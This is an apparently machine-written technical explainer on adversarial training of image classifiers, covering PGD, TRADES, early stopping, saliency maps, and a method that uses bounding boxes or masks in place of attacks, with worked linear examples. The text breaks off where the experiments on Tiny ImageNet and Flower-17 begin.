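# Using saliency maps and object annotations to guide adversarial training

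## What are adversarial training, early stopping and saliency maps?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to give the same label when an image has been changed in small, deliberate ways. At each step, the developer alters a batch of images to fool the current model, then trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels. The technique works, but it takes much longer than ordinary training, and the resulting models usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Several research groups have tried to improve it with information about which pixels in an image matter. Some get this information from boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the object, and others from saliency maps, which score each pixel by how much it matters to a model's output.

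### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to photographs that AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled all of them as ostriches. Such changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while tailored changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

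*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a model. Suppose a linear model computes a score by multiplying each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Because an image has thousands of pixels, shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the score, whereas random shifts mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

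Any test of robustness must limit how much an attacker can change an image. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible step is 1/255 of the full range. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change a red value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, and can also change every other value in the image by up to 8. Some studies instead limit the overall (Euclidean) length of the change, so their budgets are not comparable with these.

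Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested one model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, at a budget of 8/255. The model's robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. A measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a stronger attack might find adversarial examples that a weaker one missed, so researchers now often use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, for the final test.

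### The training objective and one step of the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x+\delta,\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $D$ the distribution that the images come from. $\Phi$ is the network and $\theta$ its weights. The network outputs one score for each class, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when those scores favour a wrong label. The perturbation $\delta$ is the change to the image, and the condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ keeps every entry of $\delta$ within the budget $\epsilon$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. The inner maximisation finds the change to each image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation finds the weights that make the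 average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly in reasonable time, so developers approximate it. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(\Phi(x^{t},\theta),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$. The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. PGD keeps only its sign and moves each pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget. With a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a value that starts at 100 and climbs at every step reaches 108 after four steps. The fifth step takes it to 110, and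 clipping brings it back to 108. (The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

PGD-5 takes five such steps, and PGD-20 takes twenty. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the clean image, while PGD often starts from a random point within the budget.

PGD training is adversarial training with PGD as the attack. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255. The developer has to attack the images again on every pass through the training set, because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer fool the model.

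A widely used variant is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting a model's errors under attack into two parts. Natural errors are images that the model gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary errors are images that it gets right, but that lie so close to the border between two classes that some allowed change tips them over. TRADES has one loss term for each:

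$$\mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x,\theta),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{D}\big(\Phi(x,\theta),\,\Phi(x+\delta,\theta)\big)$$

The left term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the right term, $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much the network's output changes when the image changes, regardless of the correct label. Unlike plain PGD training, this loss has a parameter, $\lambda$, that the developer can raise to favour clean accuracy or lower to favour robustness.

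### Early stopping of training and early stopping of the attack

The phrase "early stopping" has two unrelated meanings in this literature, and papers do not always make clear which they intend.

Early stopping means keeping the model from the point in training when it performed best on attacked images. The developer sets some images aside, attacks them at intervals during training, and records the model's accuracy on them (its robust accuracy) each time, then keeps the saved weights (the checkpoint) from when that accuracy peaked. In ordinary training this would make little difference, because longer training rarely does harm. In adversarial training, however, robust accuracy on new images can peak partway through and then fall, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) and named it robust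 overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used the error on attacked validation images to choose their training length in 2014, and by 2023 *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* described the practice as a default. Choosing the checkpoint by its score on the test images themselves, as Rice and colleagues did in some comparisons, tends to inflate the reported score.

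Early stopping of the attack happens inside the PGD loop, on a single training image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed it as friendly adversarial training in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. Ordinary PGD takes all its steps even if the model misclassifies the image after the second one. Their version checks the predicted label before each step. Once the label is wrong, it takes $\tau$ more steps and stops, so with $\tau = 0$ it stops at once. If the model never errs, it takes all its steps. Setting $\tau$ to the maximum number of steps gives ordinary PGD.

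Developers stop PGD early because its late steps can push an image far across the border, in among the images of another class. The model then has to learn one label for that image and a different one for the images around it, which makes training hard and can hurt clean accuracy. An image that has only just crossed the border causes less of this mixing. A developer can use both kinds of early stopping in the same training run.

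### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives each pixel a score for how much it matters to the model's output. "Attribution map" means the same thing in this report, and some authors call it a "sensitivity map".

The basic version comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with the linear model described above, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network has no such weight for each pixel. Very close to one particular image, however, a linear function approximates the network well, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels:

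$$s = \nabla_x \Phi^{c}(x)$$

$\Phi^c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ before conversion to probabilities. A large entry in $s$ marks a pixel where a small change would affect the score a lot. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. Computing $s$ requires one backward pass through the network, as in training, but the weights stay fixed.

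Plain gradient maps have two known weaknesses. They look noisy, with bright specks on pixels that seem irrelevant to a human viewer. They can also miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Take a score that rises from 0 to 1 as some input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the entire score. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, and four of them recur in work on adversarial training:

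- Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, discards negative values as the signal travels back through the network, which leaves only paths that raise the score. The maps are sharp, but they are no longer true gradients.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the feature maps of a late layer: it weights each one by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, which software can enlarge to the size of the image.
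- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps.
- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, usually a black image, to the real image, and multiplies each total by the change in that pixel. The scores then sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images.

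These methods can produce different maps for the same image and model. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that when an image contains both a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog", whereas Grad-CAM distinguishes them. There is no ground truth to show which map is correct, so Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, while Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms.

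### Bounding boxes and segmentation masks

A bounding box is a rectangle around an object. A segmentation mask marks every pixel as object or background. People draw both kinds of annotation, and some image datasets include them.

Boxes and masks can look much like a blurry saliency map, but they mark where the object is and carry no information about any model. A saliency map changes when the network's weights change, while the box around a dog stays the same for every network trained on that photograph. The two can also point to different pixels. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients for an image of a butterfly on a leaf also highlighted parts of the leaf, which a box drawn tightly around the butterfly would leave out.

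Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, deliberately blur this distinction. They define a saliency map as giving each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for the presence of the object. A mask fits this definition as well as a rescaled gradient does, and they call boxes and masks "weak saliency maps". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, distinguish the model's own map from the reference mask, and train the model to bring its map closer to the mask.

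### Slow attacks and lost clean accuracy

The methods that use this information aim at one or both of two problems with adversarial training.

Generating attacks slows adversarial training. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and all the steps come before the model learns anything from the image. The time for one pass through the training data therefore grows linearly with the number of steps, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) notes. Developers can save time without any saliency map. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) belongs to a line of work that uses single-step attacks, and *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attacks only some of the images. A method based on boxes or maps has to compete with these shortcuts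 as well as with full PGD training.

The other problem is the loss of clean accuracy. The larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and still found a substantial loss. The loss can be too small to notice on very easy data. In the Householder experiments on handwritten digits, every model stayed above 99.4%.

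Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues built a toy example in which the inputs are points on a line and the correct label flips every $\epsilon$ units. A classifier that follows the flips labels every clean point correctly, but an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can push any point into a neighbouring stretch, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that gives every point the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack. Photographs of different classes do not alternate this regularly, and how much of the loss on them is avoidable is an open question.

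## Why would a saliency map say anything about attacks?

Saliency maps and attacks both depend on how small changes to pixels affect a model's output. For a linear model with two classes, the same calculation produces both. Deep networks with many classes differ from this case in ways that limit what a developer can learn about attacks from a saliency map.

### A linear example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and a model labels it "cat" when the score $3a - b$ is positive and "dog" when it is negative. At the point $(0.2, 0.1)$ the score is 0.5, so the label is "cat". The gradient of the score is $(3, -1)$, so the first pixel matters three times as much as the second.

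An attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ lowers the score most by decreasing $a$ and increasing $b$, each by $\epsilon$. The score then falls by $4\epsilon$, because the absolute values of the weights sum to 4. It reaches zero at $\epsilon = 0.5/4 = 0.125$, where the pixels are $(0.075, 0.225)$. With any larger $\epsilon$, the attacker can change the classification from cat to dog.

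This attack is the reversed sign of the gradient. It changes both pixels equally, even though the first matters more, because under a per-pixel budget the attacker does best to change every pixel that matters by the full amount. A map that shows only absolute values, like those of Simonyan and colleagues, therefore omits the information this attacker needs most, which is the direction in which to change each pixel. The sizes do matter if the budget limits Euclidean length instead, because the shortest way to the border then follows the reversed gradient. In that case $a$ falls by 0.15, $b$ rises by 0.05, and the distance is $0.5/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.158.

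### The nearest rival class

With many classes, the attacker needs some rival class $j$ to overtake the true class $y$:

$$\Phi^j(x+\delta) > \Phi^y(x+\delta)$$

Assume that every class score is linear close to the image, so that $\Phi^i(x+\delta) \approx \Phi^i(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x\Phi^i(x)$. Putting this into both sides and rearranging gives:

$$\delta \cdot \big(\nabla_x\Phi^j(x) - \nabla_x\Phi^y(x)\big) > \Phi^y(x) - \Phi^j(x)$$

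The right side is the true class's lead over the rival. For a perturbation of a given length, the left side is largest when $\delta$ points the same way as the bracket, which is the rival's gradient minus the true class's gradient. The shortest perturbation that changes the label to $j$ therefore points in that direction, and its length is the lead divided by the length of the bracket. The attacker repeats the calculation for every rival and picks the shortest perturbation.

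*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula to build an attack. For a per-pixel budget, the sign of the difference gives the direction to change each pixel, and the lead divided by the sum of the absolute differences gives the budget required, as in the two-pixel example. The nearest rival may not be the class with the second-highest score. A rival that trails by 0.5, with absolute differences that sum to 4, requires a budget of 0.125, while one that trails by 0.9, with a sum of 9, requires only 0.1.

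### Dropping the rival

Mangla and colleagues start from the same derivation but leave out the rival class. Their perturbation direction is $-\nabla_x\Phi^y(x)$, the negative of the saliency map for the true class. This is exact for a classifier with a single score, where the other class's score is the negative of that score. For more than two classes, they call it an approximation, which avoids comparing all the rival classes.

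Their justification is an averaging argument. They assume that each rival is equally likely to be the nearest and average the directions towards all of them. With $k$ classes, the average is:

$$\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq y}\nabla_x\Phi^j(x) \;-\; \nabla_x\Phi^y(x)$$

From this they conclude that the second term alone is the most conservative choice. But even when the rivals are equally likely, the first term vanishes only if their gradients cancel out. It is also harmless if those gradients add up to a negative multiple of the true class's gradient, which happens when the scores of all classes always sum to the same number. The usual training loss depends only on differences between scores, so it enforces neither condition.

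Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that adding the same function of the image to every class score can make the gradient of any single score almost anything. The probabilities, loss and predictions don't change, so every attack succeeds or fails exactly as before. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a standard image classifier, where a small change to the network strongly distorts its Grad-CAM heatmaps without changing its output probabilities.

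The shortcut can increase the model's preference for the original class. Let an image have two pixels with values $a$ and $b$, a cat score of $5a + b$ and a dog score of $5a + 2b - 0.3$. At $(0.2, 0.1)$, the cat leads by 1.1 to 0.9. The saliency map for "cat" is $(5, 1)$, so the shortcut lowers both pixels. Lowering each by 0.1 reduces the cat score to 0.5 and the dog score to 0.2, which increases the cat's lead from 0.2 to 0.3. An attacker who compared the two gradients would leave $a$ unchanged and raise $b$.

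The premise of equally likely rivals is doubtful too, since a photograph of a cat is presumably closer to "dog" than to "truck". Nor does a developer have to drop the rivals to save computation. The gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss, which PGD uses, works out as

$$\sum_{j \neq y} p_j \big(\nabla_x\Phi^j(x) - \nabla_x\Phi^y(x)\big),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$. One backward pass thus yields an average of the correct directions, weighted towards the most likely rivals. Mangla and colleagues themselves leave the question of the closest class to future work.

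The shortcut could still work in practice, and they tested it. They moved every pixel by a fixed amount against the sign of the true class's gradient, which lowered the accuracy of both ordinary and PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). They also ran an attack based on the saliency maps from their method. The table compares its results with their results for random noise and PGD-5.

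| Attack on CIFAR-100 | Budget | Accuracy of ordinary model | Accuracy of PGD-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8/255 | 62.2% | 51.0% |
| Saliency attack | 8/255 | 6.9% | 34.8% |
| Saliency attack | 4/255 | 13.0% | 44.0% |
| PGD-5 | 4/255 | 1.9% | 31.0% |

The saliency direction is far more damaging than noise of the same size, so it carries information about where a model is vulnerable. But it is clearly weaker than PGD at the same budget. Part of that gap may come from the missing rival and part from PGD's repeated steps, but these numbers don't measure the two effects separately.

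### How linear is a network near an image?

The derivation also assumes that class scores are linear between the image and the border. Mangla and colleagues consider this assumption met because their networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear, apart from a constant, inside each one. But in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), which Mangla and colleagues cite, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues note that the nearest border typically lies outside the image's own region, so the formula can hold only approximately.

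Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested the linearity assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. Their algorithm takes a straight line between two images and computes every point on it where the network passes from one linear piece to the next. They rejected the assumption on several networks. Networks trained with DiffAI, a method for provable robustness, were much closer to linear.

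A network's output can pass through many linear pieces and still stay close to a straight line overall. Etmann and colleagues compared the distance the linear formula predicts with the distance a strong attack needed, using 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). The two distances were highly correlated on both datasets. This is good evidence for the formula as a measure of distance, but their formula keeps the nearest rival, so the result doesn't support dropping it. The predicted direction is only a starting point, so DeepFool recomputes the gradients after each step.

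### Does a robust model's map resemble the image?

Etmann and colleagues wanted to know why robust models have saliency maps in which people can recognise the object. They measured how closely a map resembles its image with a quantity they call alignment:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla_x\Phi^{c}(x)|}{\|\nabla_x\Phi^{c}(x)\|_2}$$

Here $c$ is the class the model predicts. Alignment equals the length of the image vector times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the map. It is highest when the map is a scaled copy of the image and zero when the two are at right angles.

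For a linear model with two classes and no constant term, alignment equals the Euclidean distance to the border. In the first example, the image $(0.2, 0.1)$ and the map $(3, -1)$ are 45 degrees apart, and the alignment and distance are both about 0.158. A model with the score $2a + b$ also gives this image a score of 0.5, but its map points in the same direction as the image, so the distance to the border rises to about 0.224, the full length of the image vector. Among such models, the most robust for a given image is the one whose map looks most like that image.

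Adding a constant to the score already breaks the equality, because the constant moves the border without changing the map. For ReLU networks, Etmann and colleagues proved only an inequality:

$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \|x\|_2\,\|\bar h - \bar g\|_2 + \frac{|\beta|}{\|h\|_2}$$

The left side, $\tilde\rho$, is the distance to the border according to the linear formula. The vector $g$ is the gradient of the predicted class's score, $h$ is that gradient minus the nearest rival's, and a bar means that the vector has been scaled to length 1. The second term on the right therefore accounts for using the predicted class's gradient alone. The number $\beta$ collects the contributions of the network's constant terms to the score difference. If the two extra terms are small, a large distance to the border requires large alignment. The converse does not follow, because an image with a well-aligned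 map can still lie very close to the border.

To test the relation, they made networks robust by penalising large loss gradients rather than by adversarial training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet at several penalty strengths. Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

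For individual images, robustness and alignment were closely correlated on MNIST, but Etmann and colleagues found no visible correlation for any ImageNet model they trained. They attribute the difference to the strong non-linearity of networks that can handle ImageNet. Comparing the clarity of two photographs' maps is therefore little help in predicting which photograph is easier to attack. Alignment is also an imperfect measure of clarity, because it depends on how the image encodes colour, and because the black background pixels of a digit have a value of zero and so add nothing to the product of image and map.

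### Clearer gradients in robust models

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made the observation that prompted this work. They plotted the loss gradient for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features. They also ran PGD with much larger budgets than those used in training. Images altered to fool ordinary networks still looked like noisy originals, while those altered to fool adversarially trained networks often resembled another class.

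A toy model in the same paper suggests a reason. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are each only weakly related to it. A linear classifier that combines the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse all of them with a tiny shift, which drops accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the one strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. A linear model's saliency map is its list of weights, so the ordinary classifier's map is spread thinly over many features, while the robust classifier's map concentrates on one.

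Tsipras and colleagues called their gradient experiments exploratory, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, notes that claims about robust models matching human perception rest mostly on pictures. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) found that their robust networks had sparse saliency maps that followed the outlines of objects, then tested whether the networks' behaviour also depended more on shape. They used style transfer to replace the textures in Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, while keeping the shapes. Of the images each network had classified correctly before the change, an ordinary network still got 7.3% right and a PGD-trained one 18.8%. A deliberately undertrained network got 7.2%, so lower clean accuracy alone does not explain the difference.

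*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. Natural images fill only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel combinations. A small step along the surface turns one plausible picture into another, while a step off it adds something like static. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise, a model's reaction to off-manifold changes is small relative to its overall reaction exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. Such a gradient looks meaningful because it describes a change from one natural image to another.

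Robust training does not single out off-manifold directions, so the claim that it suppresses sensitivity to them in particular needs justification. The proposed explanation is that the model needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell classes apart, but can lose its sensitivity to off-manifold changes without misclassifying more training images. This step rests on experiments rather than a rigorous proof.

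In those experiments, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, including PGD, at increasing strengths. To measure clarity, they compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned what natural images look like. As training put more weight on robustness, the networks first became less sensitive off the manifold, and their gradients became clearer. Beyond a moderate level of robustness, sensitivity along the manifold fell as well, accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients became less clear.

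Two papers from 2026 report related patterns. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* finds that the set of inputs a network classifies as a given concept has fewer dimensions in more robust networks. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* studies attackers who try to reconstruct a model's training data. It finds more recognisable structure in the gradients of more robust models, which helps explain why those models leak more training data.

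### Sparser maps that can be less stable

A saliency map can be clear without being reliable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three datasets, measuring the sparsity of their maps with the Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels hold most of the total score. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68 for plain gradient maps. The maps also changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image.

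A second measure of stability, which relates the change in the map to the change in the model's output, got worse on all three datasets. It rose (lower is better) from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Part of this may be due to how the measure is defined, because when an adversarially trained model's output barely changes, even a modest change in its map is large by comparison.

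Bhusal and colleagues recovered some of the lost stability by blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. They asked 65 graduate students to rate from one to five whether the saliency maps gave enough information to understand the model's decision. Maps from ordinary networks averaged 2.08, those from adversarially trained networks 2.99, and those from networks trained with blurring 3.33. Some participants described the adversarially trained networks' maps as sharp but missing parts of the object's structure.

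### Two claims in opposite directions

The evidence so far supports the claim that robust models tend to have clear saliency maps. This is a tendency across models, and it holds only up to the point where robust training becomes excessive. In nearly all of these experiments, researchers made a model robust and then looked at its maps, so the results cannot show whether giving a model clear maps would make it robust.

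The second claim is not true of every clear map. Adding a suitable function to all of a fragile classifier's class scores, as Srinivas and Fleuret describe, can make the map for a single class arbitrarily clear while leaving the classifier just as fragile. They also found that gradients become clearer when a network learns to model the distribution of its training images, but they only conjectured that this would also make the network robust.

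Some results hint that the second claim is true. In the simplest linear models, alignment and robustness are the same number, so raising one raises the other. Tsipras and colleagues also used ordinary training to fit a linear classifier for handwritten fives and sevens on only the pixels that correlate well with the label. The classifier was robust, though it lost some clean accuracy. Etmann and colleagues suggested rewarding alignment during training, but warned that their proposed penalty would also shrink the gradients, which can by itself make a model more robust. The same confound applies to later experiments that train networks to have clear gradients.

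Saliency-based adversarial training (SAT), the method of Mangla and colleagues, perturbs the training images according to a fixed map from an annotation or another model, rather than training the model to produce a clear map. This requires a further assumption, because the derivation from local linearity concerns the gradients of the model under attack, at its current weights, and gives no guarantee for a map from any other source.

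## How can a bounding box or mask stand in for an attack?

When a dataset includes bounding boxes or masks, Mangla and colleagues build the SAT perturbations directly from them instead of running an attack. This avoids the slow part of PGD training, which is the search for the change that most hurts the current model. Without that search, only experiments can show whether the trained model is robust.

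### The algorithm

A box or mask is usually a single-channel image, so SAT first copies it across the three colour channels. Each colour value $i$ of each pixel then gets a score:

$$\tilde{s}[i] = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{inside the box or mask} \\ -1 & \text{outside} \end{cases}$$

At epoch $t$ (the $t$-th pass through the training data), SAT draws each component of the perturbation separately:

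$$\delta^t[i] = \begin{cases} z[i] & \text{with probability } \alpha^t \\ -\tilde{s}[i] & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha^t \end{cases}$$

Here $z[i]$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets in advance. The training image becomes $x + \epsilon_0\,\delta^t$, with $\epsilon_0 = 8/255$, clipped to the valid range of pixel values. The developer then runs an ordinary training step on this image. Users of the finished model don't need to supply boxes.

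Written in the same form as the objective of Mądry and colleagues, SAT solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x+\epsilon_0\,\delta^t,\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The training objective no longer includes a maximum over $\delta$. Because $\delta^t$ does not depend on the weights $\theta$, two networks with different weaknesses would train on the same kind of perturbed images.

The minus sign in front of $\tilde{s}$ comes from the derivation in the previous section, where an attacker moves each pixel against the gradient of the true class's score. This requires knowing whether brightening each pixel raises or lowers the score. A box gives only the object's location, so the formula assigns the direction by convention, darkening everything inside the box and brightening everything outside. This is a sensible guess for a white digit on a black background, because it makes the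 digit fainter, but it makes a black cat on a pale sofa stand out more.

### From noise to the box

The schedule is meant to imitate PGD training. Mangla and colleagues plotted the PGD-5 perturbations for a ResNet-34 at different stages of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Early on, when the weights were still poor, the perturbations looked random. Later they matched the parts of the image that distinguish its class. SAT therefore starts with mostly random signs and gradually replaces them with the signs from the annotation.

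The schedule uses $\alpha = 0.6^{1/10}$, or about 0.95, so that $\alpha^{10} = 0.6$. At epoch 10, 60% of the components are random and 40% come from the box. Half of the random ones have the same sign as the box pattern, so 70% of the values inside the box go down and 30% go up. The table shows more of the schedule.

| Epoch | Random share | Values inside the box that go down | Average shift inside the box |
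|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 52% | −0.4/255 |
| 10 | 60% | 70% | −3.2/255 |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | −5.1/255 |
| 50 | 8% | 96% | −7.4/255 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.7% | −8.0/255 |

Take a value of 0.50 inside the box. At epoch 10 it becomes 0.469 on about seven passes in ten and 0.531 on the others. By epoch 50 it is almost always 0.469, while a value of 0.50 in the background is almost always 0.531. (The pseudocode in the paper advances $t$ with every batch, which would use up the random phase within the first epoch. The surrounding text speaks of epochs, and the chosen $\alpha$ only makes sense that way.)

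SAT training lasts 200 epochs, so throughout the second half the model sees practically the same altered copy of each image on every pass. In PGD training, the attack stops targeting weaknesses that training has repaired, but SAT has no equivalent mechanism.

SAT also imitates PGD only loosely because it perturbs the background as much as the object, whereas late PGD perturbations may concentrate on the object. SAT changes every value in the image by 8/255, and only the sign varies.

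### Why the box pattern is a weak attack

The two-pixel model from the previous section shows what goes wrong. It labels an image "cat" when $3a - b$ is positive, and the image $(0.2, 0.1)$ scores 0.5. The best attack lowers $a$ and raises $b$, and it needs a budget of 0.125.

If a box is drawn around both pixels, the box pattern lowers both. Lowering $a$ by $\epsilon$ reduces the score by $3\epsilon$, but lowering $b$ by the same amount raises it by $\epsilon$, so the score falls by only $2\epsilon$. It reaches zero at $\epsilon = 0.25$, twice the $\epsilon$ of the real attack (ignoring that pixel values cannot go below zero). A box around $a$ alone would happen to produce the ideal attack. A box around $b$ alone would raise $a$ and lower $b$, which adds $4\epsilon$ to the cat score.

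The pattern also doesn't depend on the label. At $(0.1, 0.5)$ the score is −0.2 and the model predicts "dog". An attacker would raise $a$ and lower $b$ to push the score above zero. A box around both pixels lowers both, so the score falls to $-0.2 - 2\epsilon$ and the model becomes more confident in "dog".

The box pattern gets weaker relative to the best attack as the number of pixels grows. An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 colour values. Suppose a linear model gives them weights of equal size $m$ and random sign. The best attack moves the score by $12{,}288\,m\epsilon$. With the box pattern, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about $\sqrt{12{,}288} \approx 111$ times $m\epsilon$, which is less than 1% as much and as likely to help the model as to hurt it. Random noise of the same size does equally well, so if the gradients of real networks were this disordered,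 a box would carry no information about attacks.

Real gradients have some structure, but mostly at short range. *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) computed PGD perturbations for an ordinary classifier on every image in a test set and measured how similar the perturbation is at two pixels a given distance apart. Nearby pixels were correlated, but the correlation fell with distance much faster than it did in the images themselves. An attack therefore tends to change neighbouring pixels in similar ways, while its changes on opposite sides of an object are mostly unrelated. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) uses the same property to detect attacks. It describes their perturbations as noise with little long-range correlation, unlike natural images, which are mostly smooth between edges. A filled rectangle is very different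 from such noise because all its pixels have the same value.

The mismatch may be smaller for robust models. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) split perturbations into frequencies, with low frequencies corresponding to patterns that change slowly across the image. Perturbations against an ordinary network were spread evenly over all frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them towards the low ones. A filled box is mostly low-frequency, so it resembles an attack on a robust model somewhat more than an attack on an ordinary one. That would be a reason to combine boxes with PGD training rather than use them alone, although nobody has tested whether this similarity explains the results below.

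### Boxes and masks compared with random noise

Mangla and colleagues tested SAT with annotations on two datasets, using a ResNet-34 for both. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each and comes with bounding boxes. Flower-17 has 17 kinds of flower with 80 photographs each and comes with segmentation masks.

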